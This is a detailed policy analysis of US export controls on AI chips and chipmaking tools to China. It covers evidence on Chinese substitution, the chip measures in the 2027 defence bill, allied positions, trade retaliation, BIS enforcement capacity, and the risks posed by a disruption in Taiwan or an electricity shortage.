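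Huang has a commercial interest in selling chips to China, but others make the same argument. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, writes that cutting off willing Chinese customers only helps the Communist Party reach the self-sufficiency it already wanted. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) also expect American pressure to speed up the move to domestic chips. Their view is weak evidence because Global Times is state-run and Beijing would like Washington to think the controls are futile.

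CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, makes the best case that the controls speed up Chinese substitutes. Beijing spent decades pressing Chinese companies to buy local chips, with disappointing results. It wanted local firms to supply 70% of the country's chips by 2025, but they reached about 30% despite an estimated $150 billion of public money. Buyers held out because foreign chips were better. On this view, the controls gave buyers their own reason to switch, since they might lose any foreign supplier, and this aligned their demand with what Chinese suppliers were developing.

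### The reply

Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency began long before the 2022 controls. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls on the U.S. and Chinese*, Gregory Allen cites a 2006 government plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors and a 2015 roadmap that set targets for individual types of machine, including a Chinese immersion DUV machine before 2025 and an EUV machine before 2030. China set the EUV target four years before the Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped SMIC from buying an EUV machine.

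Allen accepts that American actions strengthened Chinese resolve. In April 2018 Washington blocked sales of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, and Chinese leaders treated this as a turning point. A year later the flash memory maker YMTC, which faced no significant American controls at the time, began removing American technology from its supply chain. The project took more than 800 full-time staff at YMTC and its suppliers. The case supports the critics, because fear of controls changed what the company did. But it also suggests that relaxing the rules now would achieve little, since Chinese companies would expect Washington to tighten them again.

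Demand for a substitute also doesn't ensure that Chinese firms can make one. China came to dominate solar cells, and the machines that make them, without any American controls on that equipment. Its electric car industry grew with Tesla's help. Chinese firms have made less progress with chipmaking tools, which are far more complex. Allen also collected data on research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers, which grew extremely fast from 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021. If the 2022 controls had set off a boom, growth should have sped up. But his data leave out Huawei's tool subsidiaries and the lithography company SMEE, so they could miss a large part of the response.

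The claim about lost American revenue is weakest for AI chips. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Nvidia has had more orders than it could fill since 2022, so a chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for another customer, usually an American one. The same paper puts Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers at $17 billion in the year to January 2025. By October 2026 Nvidia's data centre business was earning more than six times that in a single quarter. If chips become plentiful, lost Chinese sales will matter more.

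Supporters of the controls also point to what Chinese developers could do with more chips. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

### Why chips and tools need separate answers

The argument depends on Chinese suppliers being short of customers, but Huawei had sold all its Ascend 910Cs by August 2026, so one more customer could not have raised its output. A captive market still lets Huawei charge higher prices and invest the profits, and it gives programmers a reason to learn CANN, Huawei's alternative to Nvidia's CUDA software. In early 2025 DeepSeek thought CANN was years from being a workable alternative, but in April 2026 it released a model optimised for Ascend chips. The restrictions on chip sales have probably helped Huawei most in software.

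Beijing's own restrictions are now a major reason that market remains captive. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the latest change in American rules cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. That should have exposed Huawei to much stronger competition, but Beijing kept most of the newly permitted H200s out.

Something similar happened in 2020. Chinese leaders had ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to remove all foreign technology within three years, and Huawei was preparing to supply them with AI chips made by TSMC. Then Washington cut off Huawei's chip production at TSMC, and Huawei couldn't meet the demand Beijing had created. CSIS notes that Nvidia benefited.

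A rough calculation shows how large the self-defeat effect would have to be for chips. Suppose China had imported one million H200s in 2026, equivalent to one million H100s, or 4.3% of Nvidia's output that year. In the optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei's output is 3% to 4.5% of Nvidia's, assuming that Nvidia's doubles in both 2029 and 2030. If competition from the H200s reduced Huawei's output only in 2030, it would have to eliminate nearly all of that output to cancel out the imports. A smaller cut would be enough if it lasted, such as 20% for five years. But one year's imports are unlikely to have such a lasting effect, and repeating them every year would give China another batch of chips each time.

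Chinese toolmakers did lack customers. A chip factory can lose a lot of money by putting an untested machine on a production line, so it has little reason to try one while it can buy a proven foreign model. Shivakumar and colleagues report that Chinese toolmakers had 10% to 15% of their home market before the controls tightened, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. In etching and deposition they had 40%. These gains probably came mostly from older production processes. But CSIS's sources said in late 2024 that etching, deposition and inspection tools were the bottleneck in SMIC's 7-nanometre production, so progress in etching and deposition could eventually matter for AI chips.

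Chinese toolmakers' market share can also rise without any growth in their sales. If Chinese factories bought $12.5 billion of local tools in both years but cut their foreign purchases from $37.5 billion to $23 billion, the local share would rise from 25% to 35%. Some drop in foreign purchases was likely after years of stockpiling. Sales in yuan or dollars are therefore a better measure of Chinese toolmakers' gains.

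The tool controls also hurt Chinese toolmakers directly. Until October 2022 they could usually buy American components and hire American experts, and now they mostly can't. Even if demand for a Chinese EUV machine rises, toolmakers still need the mirrors and lasers to build one.

The effect of each kind of control depends on the other:

| | Chipmaking tools on sale | Chipmaking tools restricted |
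|---|---|---|
| **AI chips on sale** | China gets American chips and can expand its own production | China gets American chips, and Huawei faces competition but can make few chips anyway |
| **AI chips restricted** | Huawei gets a captive market and the means to supply it | Huawei gets a captive market that it cannot fully supply |

The argument that the controls are self-defeating is strongest in the bottom left cell. Current policy is closest to the bottom right cell, but gaps in the tool controls move it toward the bottom left.

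### Evidence from Chinese firms

The most careful study of the Chinese response, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), examines an older rule. In 2007 the United States began requiring licences for certain exports to China if the seller knew, or should have known, that they were for military use. The government had proposed to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. The study uses data from 2000 to 2013 to compare Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, before and after the rule.

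| Change at importers of controlled products, relative to the comparison firms | |
|---|---|
| Imports of those products from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of those products from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the controlled products | +65.1% |

Chinese suppliers of the controlled products also filed 361% more related patent applications, but this was an increase of only 0.07 applications per firm each year, from a starting point of about 0.02. Liu and colleagues had to identify these suppliers from 2014 tax invoices. Some of them may have entered the business because of the rule, which would make them an unusually inventive group.

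The main finding is still good evidence that controls can increase innovation. The two groups of firms had similar patenting trends before 2007, and the rise also appears in granted patents, so it doesn't just reflect weak applications. The result for research spending is less secure, because it loses statistical significance when the researchers match firms more closely.

It is harder to tell whether the firms replaced what they had lost. Their total imports of the controlled products stayed well below the comparison group's, and their sales fell by 3.4%. A firm can also hold a patent without being able to build a machine that works in a factory, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra innovation led to lasting gains in technology or productivity. The 2007 rule was also much narrower than today's controls, which cover whole groups of machines and are meant to stop allies from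 supplying them.

CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* describes another study, which found that controls between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese technology firms to produce more high-quality innovations. That period ended before the main controls on AI chips and tools.

Subsidies further complicate these tests. Liu and colleagues cite Nigmatulina (2021), who found that Russian companies sanctioned after the 2014 annexation of Crimea did better because the Russian government subsidised them. A Chinese chipmaker that grows after a new control may likewise have grown because of state money, some of which it would have received anyway. Studies of patents and suppliers can't show how much of the growth the control caused without data on subsidies, and they also miss any companies founded because of the controls.

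### Evidence from American firms

*Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, examines how American companies are affected when Washington restricts their Chinese customers. It compares these suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. In the 20 days after Washington listed a customer, an affected supplier's shares fell by 2.5% more than expected from market movements, or by $857 million on average. Multiplying that by the 156 suppliers gives a total of about $130 billion.

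Over the following three years, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, relative to the comparison firms. They cut ties with Chinese customers that weren't on any list and did not find enough new customers elsewhere to make up for them. Their capital spending did not fall significantly. The listed Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers and kept roughly the same number of suppliers overall.

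The comparison supports the first half of the critics' argument, that controls cost American firms money. Crosignani and colleagues did not include research spending among their main outcomes, so the paper doesn't test the second half. Their supplier counts also don't show how good the new Chinese suppliers were. The $130 billion is a fall in market value over many listings in several industries between 2010 and 2022. CEPA's article mistakenly attributes it to "the new controls", and other writers could easily repeat the figure as the cost of the AI chip rules.

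In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher looked directly at research by the 30 companies in a leading semiconductor share index. He used their calls with investors to decide which ones the controls had affected, and compared the two years before each set of controls with the two years after.

| Change over two years | Affected companies | Other companies |
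|---|---|---|
| Research spending after the 2019 controls on Huawei | About +30% | About +30% |
| Patent filings after the 2019 controls on Huawei | +21% | +12% |
| Research spending after the October 2022 controls | +68% | +27% |

The last row does not mean that controls are good for research. As Schumacher points out, the companies that sold advanced chips to China also profited most from the AI boom. Without the controls, their research spending might have risen by more than 68%. The sample also includes only companies that were in the index in September 2024, which leaves out any that had shrunk too much to qualify. The study rules out a collapse in research at the leading firms, but not a modest loss hidden by the boom.

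ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) uses an economic model to estimate what would happen if American chip companies lost the Chinese market altogether. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Semiconductor Export Controls*, a summary of the report, gives a loss of $77 billion in sales in the first year and a 24% fall in research spending, or $14 billion. These figures cover all chips, including many that American firms may still sell there, so they do not measure the cost of the present controls. The fall in research follows from the model's assumption that companies cut research when revenue falls. Schumacher's figures show that research can grow quickly under controls if revenue from other customers grows faster.

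The controls have one well-documented drawback that has little to do with research. Early versions applied mainly to goods shipped from American soil, which encouraged toolmakers to expand their factories in Singapore and Malaysia instead. The three largest American toolmakers used to ship most of what they sold to China from the United States, but Allen found that the ratio of their sales in China to American exports of chipmaking tools to China rose from 1.1 in 2016 to 3.1 in 2024.

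### Cold War computers and commercial satellites

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. It restricted transistors from the mid-1950s, and later computers and chipmaking equipment. Soviet engineers copied IBM computers and Intel processors, and Soviet chipmakers had a home market almost entirely to themselves, but they still fell further behind.

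Like the present tool controls, CoCom involved several allied countries and covered the means of production. The Soviet case shows that a captive market is not enough to create a competitive chip industry. But the controls were not the only cause of the Soviet failure, because central planning gave factories little reason to improve. Chinese chipmakers compete with one another, supply an electronics industry that sells worldwide, and can still buy foreign machines for older kinds of chip, so they should learn much faster than Soviet factories did.

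American satellite controls had a different outcome. In 1999, after allegations that American companies had helped China improve its rockets, Washington put commercial communications satellites on its list of munitions, so even sales to allies needed a State Department licence. A European manufacturer responded by offering satellites without controlled American parts, and China launched some of them. American companies lost market share, but satellite orders slumped at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much the controls contributed. In 2014 Washington moved most commercial satellites back to the ordinary export list but kept the ban on sending them to China.

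European companies could already build good satellites, but no company outside the American supply chain can make comparable AI chips in large numbers. The satellite case is a better guide to chipmaking tools, since Dutch and Japanese companies increased their sales to restricted Chinese factories while American sales fell. It is also a warning about controls that burden friendly countries. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* suggests that foreign companies may avoid American suppliers for fear of future restrictions. The AI Diffusion Rule, with its worldwide licence requirements, would have come closest to repeating the satellite policy.

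In both the satellite case and this version of the tool problem, the main winners are rival suppliers in allied countries. This hurts American firms, but aligning allied controls can reduce the harm. The allied suppliers' gains do not show that controls make the target country more capable.

### Observations that would tell the two views apart

Growth in Chinese chip production fits both views, since Beijing was funding it before the controls and the controls may have added to it. The next table lists observations that should distinguish the two views.

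| Observation | If the controls speed up substitutes | If substitutes would have come anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of Chinese tools, by type of machine | Grow faster after a control on that type | Depend mainly on how hard the machine is to make |
| Huawei's plans if Beijing lets in large numbers of H200s | Huawei loses orders and expands more slowly | Huawei still sells everything and keeps expanding |
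| State funding after Washington relaxes a rule | Falls | Stays the same or rises |
| Chinese chips in countries that can also buy Nvidia's | Start to win on price and quality | Win mainly where buyers have political reasons |
| Research at American firms once AI chips are plentiful | Falls behind at firms that lost the most Chinese sales | Grows at similar rates whatever their lost sales |

There is already some evidence on the third row. When Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing limited imports and went on promoting domestic chips, as we would expect if the reply is right. One year is a short test, though, and Chinese officials may have assumed that the permission wouldn't last.

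The first row offers the best chance of a clear answer soon. A fair test would follow the method of Liu and colleagues and compare machines that are about equally hard to copy, some just inside a new rule and some just outside it. Simply comparing controlled and uncontrolled machines would be unfair to the critics, because governments tend to control the machines that are hardest to copy. Washington added more types of tool to its controls in December 2024, so sales figures for 2025 and 2026 could be used for this test. If Chinese sales of the newly controlled types pulled clearly ahead of sales of similar uncontrolled ones, the critics would be right about tools, though not necessarily about chips.

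## Judging whether governments will keep the controls in place

A change in US policy could shrink the American lead faster than Chinese engineers could. If Washington let Chinese companies buy a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would gain 2.3 million H100-equivalents, about twice what all Chinese chip designers will probably produce this year. Dropping the controls on chipmaking tools would take years to have as large an effect, but it would be harder to undo because Chinese factories would keep the machines.

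An assessor should check six conditions:

1. Congress has put the limits on chip sales into law, so a president cannot trade them away.
2. The Netherlands and Japan restrict the same tools as the United States, including servicing.
3. The trade truce with China holds without new American concessions on chips or tools.
4. BIS has enough staff and information to catch violations.
5. TSMC's factories and the packaging plants in Taiwan keep running.
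6. American data centres can get enough electricity to use the chips their owners buy.

A shutdown in Taiwan or a power shortage could shrink the lead even if every control stayed in place.

### Why Washington loosened the rules and then tightened them

Trade talks, company lobbying and the prospect of revenue all pushed towards looser rules in 2025. In July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the return of the H20 to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. The government also took a share of the proceeds from the H20 and later from the H200. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed the GAIN AI Act from the 2025 defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. The January 2026 rule on the H200 includes a weaker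 version of this idea in the certifications it requires.

BIS issued the remote-access rule in November 2026, while the Singaporean company Megaspeed was under investigation for smuggling.

The scandal probably affected the timing of the rule more than its content. BIS had been mapping Chinese rentals since August, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested on 12 November that the rule could help the department answer its critics. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) also reports that the rule is 132 pages long, which would be hard to write in a few days.

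Stan reports that BIS, unusually, said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. This suggests that officials outside the Commerce Department wanted tighter controls than the department had been producing. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing also sees divisions within the administration as a cause of the new curbs. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) quotes her advice that Chinese officials negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier side before the G20 summit in Miami in December.

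Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, within two weeks of his departure. It had rejected his offer to return, but reversed itself after President Trump publicly called for his reinstatement. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said, according to Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Trump also said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law, but Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, reports that he told Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of its compliance with export controls. Several congressional investigations remain open.

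The November rule may therefore not mark a lasting change of direction. The president is close to Huang and wants good relations with Xi Jinping, and the January rule that opened the Chinese market to the H200 is still in force. Nvidia stopped the shipments itself, so it could resume them without a change in the law. However, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said in late November that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

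BIS can also change its rules quickly, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it skip public comment. It used that power to extend the suspension of the Affiliates Rule and, a week later, to impose the remote-access rule. Limits that Congress writes into law would last longer, because only another act of Congress could remove them.

### The bills before Congress

On 8 December 2026 the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the annual defence bill, which includes three chip measures. Being in this bill gives them a good chance of becoming law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also covers warships, intelligence agencies, forests and water projects, so few members will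 decide their vote on chips alone.

The table mainly follows Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), a detailed Korean account of the text.

| Measure | What it would change |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | The Commerce Department would have to refuse all licences to sell chips above a performance threshold to Chinese companies, and could not change the threshold for 18 months. For weaker controlled chips, it would have to send each application and draft licence to Congress at least 15 days before approval. |
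| Chip Security Act | AI chips for data centres abroad would need a security mechanism that helps detect diversion. |
| MATCH Act | Country-wide controls would cover ASML's immersion DUV machines and advanced bonding tools. If allies did not adopt similar controls, American rules would extend to their equipment. |
| Remote-access provision | Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad would need a licence above a certain scale. |

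The Blackwell ban would have little immediate effect on Chinese computing power, since the January rule's performance limit already excludes those chips from easier review. It would mainly stop the president from offering them to Beijing. If the bill became law at the end of December, the ban would last until at least mid-2028. Huawei does not expect a chip close to Nvidia's first Blackwell model until late that year, so Chinese companies would still want Blackwells when the ban could first end.

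The law would also keep the existing cap on shipments of weaker chips to China, which is loose. The cap is 50% of the volume shipped to the US, so if Nvidia sold a chip only in those two countries, China could receive a third of the total.

The MATCH Act could make the largest difference to Chinese production in the long run. It would close much of the gaps in the present rules on ASML's older immersion machines and on bonding tools for stacked chips. The act was stronger in its original form, but McGuire says it would still require a ban on using American technology in several important tools that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

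The Commerce Department would have 150 days, until about the end of May 2027, to issue the tool rules. Chinese factories would probably use that time to stockpile tools, as Chinese buyers did with Samsung's memory in December 2024. A surge in Chinese lithography machine imports that spring would therefore suggest that buyers expect the controls to work.

A trusted server could check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds to reply. Such checks would make missing chips much easier to find, but they would not help with chips already sold without the feature or show who was renting a chip.

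The Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill that passed the House in January 2026, would give BIS authority over Chinese rentals both abroad and in the United States. The defence bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access, which would make the November policy harder to withdraw. But Busan Ilbo describes the provision as covering chips "abroad", so an assessor should check whether the final law also covers data centres on American soil. If it doesn't, Chinese companies could still legally build their own data centres in the United States and use them from China, which Nanos and colleagues point out is an even larger gap than renting.

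None of this was law by 9 December, because the House, the Senate and the president still had to approve the bill. A dispute unrelated to chips could delay it. An earlier version passed the House by only 216 votes to 212 in July, and the vote was close mostly because Democrats objected to the war in Iran (Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). But the chip measures have support in both parties. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed to enter the bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

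A veto is possible, but Congress might override it, as it did when Trump vetoed the defence bill for 2021. If the chip measures fail this month, supporters will probably try again, since Republican Representative Michael McCaul expects bipartisan support for chip controls in the next Congress too.

### What allies gain and lose

| | Main gain from the controls | Main cost | Washington's leverage |
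|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Slower Chinese competition for ASML in the long run | Chinese sales of ASML and Besi | American parts, such as the light sources in ASML's machines |
| Japan | Slower Chinese competition for its toolmakers | Chinese sales of Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon | American technology in Japanese tools, and the security alliance |
| South Korea | Less competition from CXMT in memory | Chinese memory sales, and doubts about Korean factories in China | Licences for American tools in those factories |
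| Taiwan | Less competition from SMIC | Chinese customers for TSMC | American tools and customers, and military support |

The gains from export controls are uncertain and mostly in the future, while the costs are immediate. If critics are right that the controls speed up China's development of substitutes, the result could be a loss even in the long run.

The Dutch government is the most openly opposed. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Foreign Trade Minister Sjoerdsma planned talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December to try to stop the MATCH Act. The government holds that the Netherlands should decide what Dutch companies export. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also wants allies to agree on restrictions through consultation.

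ASML could absorb the loss more easily than two years ago. China now provides about a fifth of its revenue, down from 36% in 2024, and only part of that comes from immersion machines. Besi may have more to lose, because it relies more on Chinese customers and the act covers its speciality, hybrid bonding.

Washington could make it very hard for ASML to ignore an American ban by threatening to cut off its supply of American parts, but carrying out the threat would hurt both sides. ASML is the only supplier of the EUV machines that TSMC uses to make Nvidia's chips, so cutting it off would damage the American lead that the policy is supposed to protect. The threat is more believable if Washington limits it to machines bound for China.

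South Korea has won an important exemption. Factories that already exist in China would be exempt from the new country-wide tool controls if their owners are based outside China and other countries of concern. Samsung and SK Hynix should therefore be able to keep equipping their Chinese plants, and the same wording seems to protect TSMC's plant in Nanjing. The exemption makes the law easier for allies to accept, but it leaves advanced tools in China. Korean companies would also have to accept tracking features in the Nvidia chips they import.

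Taiwan is least able to refuse American export controls, because TSMC depends on American tools and sells mostly to American companies, and the island relies on American weapons. Taiwan's main contribution is to keep Chinese customers from ordering advanced chips through intermediaries, as Huawei did through Sophgo.

Governments that formally agree to the same controls may not enforce them equally. The best test is whether Chinese imports of controlled tools from the Netherlands and Japan fall after the rules take effect, and whether engineers from those countries stop servicing the machines that SMIC already has. Servicing matters because SMIC could run its existing immersion machines for years.

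### Chinese minerals and the trade truce

China can retaliate because it dominates the supply of several materials that American industry needs. Rare earths go into the strong magnets used in motors, weapons and factory machines. Gallium and germanium go into optical equipment and some chips.

| Date | Chinese action | American response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a day after new American controls on tools and memory | Kept the controls |
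| April 2025 | Restricted some rare earths and banned dual-use exports to 16 American organisations during a tariff dispute | Restricted chip-design software in May, lifted the restriction in July, and reopened H20 sales |
| October 2025 | Greatly widened the rare-earth controls and added some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, after the Affiliates Rule | Suspended the Affiliates Rule |
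| November 2026 | Threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule | Had kept the rule as of early December |

China paused the wider rare-earth controls for a year in November 2025 and later extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports a similar two-month extension for the 16 U.S. organisations. Washington announced its own extensions at the same time, after a video call between negotiators (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026). BIS also kept the Affiliates Rule on hold until 10 January. The matching dates are strong evidence that the two governments treat these measures as one bargain.

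Most of the controls Washington gave up were new. The restriction on design software lasted about five weeks, the Affiliates Rule about six, and the H20 licence requirement a few months. The main controls on tools and on Nvidia's best chips stayed in place through every round. The H200 is an exception, because American rules had kept it out of China from the start, and Washington seems to have got little from Beijing for giving that up. If this pattern continues, the remote-access rule is more at risk than the older tool controls.

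So far Beijing has reacted mildly to that rule. The Commerce Ministry objected the day after its release, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two presidents left chips and export controls unresolved when they met on 19 November. A few days later China nonetheless extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US until 27 January 2027 (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). Beijing may be holding back because it hopes to win over Trump. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) think Xi has gained more than Trump from their three summits this year.

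The defence bill would make the next round harder to settle. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) shows that Beijing was already objecting to the three chip measures in July. If those measures become law, Trump could still offer lower tariffs or a looser remote-access threshold, but not Blackwell chips.

The truce faces several tests in early 2027. The suspensions end on 10 and 27 January, and existing data centres need remote-access licences by 17 February. If BIS raised the threshold or approved most applications soon after a trade deal, that would probably be a concession to Beijing, though it could also be a response to complaints from American companies.

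### The size of BIS and the size of its task

BIS is a small agency. In fiscal 2025 it had fewer than 600 staff and a budget of $191 million, which Congress raised to about $235 million for 2026. Nvidia's data-centre business now earns that much in about five hours. In the early 2020s BIS handled around 40,000 licence applications a year for goods of every kind. It had 11 export control officers abroad, one of whom covered all of South-east Asia and Australia.

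In 2023 BIS made about 1,500 checks worldwide on how buyers were using American goods. By comparison, SemiAnalysis's trade figures for Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 imply about 27,500 AI servers. Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion of deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, about 50 times the annual budget of the agency that was supposed to check them.

The November rule adds a lot of work, and the defence bill would add more, including notices to Congress, tracking standards and new tool rules. The bill would also give the government 210 days to decide whether to restrict companies that help others copy American AI models by collecting the models' answers in bulk.

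Enforcement is less hopeless than a comparison of budgets with sales suggests. Nearly all the chips come from one company and pass through a few server makers, so BIS can achieve a lot by making those companies fear penalties. After the November rule, Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers in South-east Asia that they could not ship servers already on order. The rule also exposes countries that tolerate evasion to import restrictions and new licence requirements.

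But companies may become less careful once the scandal fades. An assessor should look for more BIS officers in Asia, regular penalties against large firms, and faster discovery of missing chips. A bigger budget alone would be weak evidence, because new investigators take time to train and BIS could assign them to other work.

### A disruption in Taiwan

A war, blockade or earthquake that stopped production in Taiwan would leave the United States with the chips it already had but few new ones. TSMC also makes wafers in Arizona, but nearly all advanced AI chips are still packaged in Taiwan. Samsung and Intel could take over some production, but designers would first have to adapt their chips, which could take a year or more.

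The effect on the lead depends on how long production stops. Suppose the world has 66 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, with 72% (about 47.5 million) in the United States and 10% (6.6 million) in China. The stock has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so a six-month halt would leave the world with about 45% less computing power than it would otherwise have had. But China would add only about a million H100-equivalents in that time, so the American lead would shrink from about seven to one to about six to one.

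A permanent halt would be very different. If the United States gained no new chips and Chinese output kept growing from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, China would match the American stock in the following year:

| Chinese output each year | China matches the American stock |
|---|---|
| Doubles | 2031 |
| Triples | 2029 |

Those dates are several years earlier than the ones in forecasts based on normal production. They are too early for most realistic cases, because American companies would find other factories, and a war would probably cut Chinese chipmakers off from foreign tools, parts and memory. Still, the calculation shows that the lead depends on Taiwan at least as much as on the controls. More advanced packaging in the United States would reduce that dependence, but new American wafer factories would help much less if their output still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

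### A shortage of electricity

The United States also needs enough power for its new chips. At about two kilowatts per chip, Nvidia's expected 2026 output of 5.9 million chips needs almost 12 gigawatts for computing equipment. If 78% of the chips go to American sites, those sites need about 9 gigawatts, or 11.5 including cooling and other building loads. That is about two-fifths of the 29 gigawatts that the International Data Center Authority counts for all existing American data centres.

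If American sites could power only three-quarters of these chips, more than a million would have to wait in storage or go abroad. Cloud companies would probably send many of them to the Gulf or South-east Asia. American companies would then own the same share of chips, but a smaller share would be in the United States, and those abroad would be easier to smuggle or rent to Chinese companies.

China has more room to expand its electricity supply, but Huawei's chips need about two and a half times as much power to do the same computing, and China is short of chips.

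An American power shortage could therefore help China most by weakening the case for the controls, which rests partly on the shortage of Nvidia's chips. If American companies could not power all the chips they wanted, Nvidia would have unsold stock and a much stronger argument for selling it to China. An assessor could track this risk by how many chips are waiting for electricity, as some of CoreWeave's were at the end of 2025.
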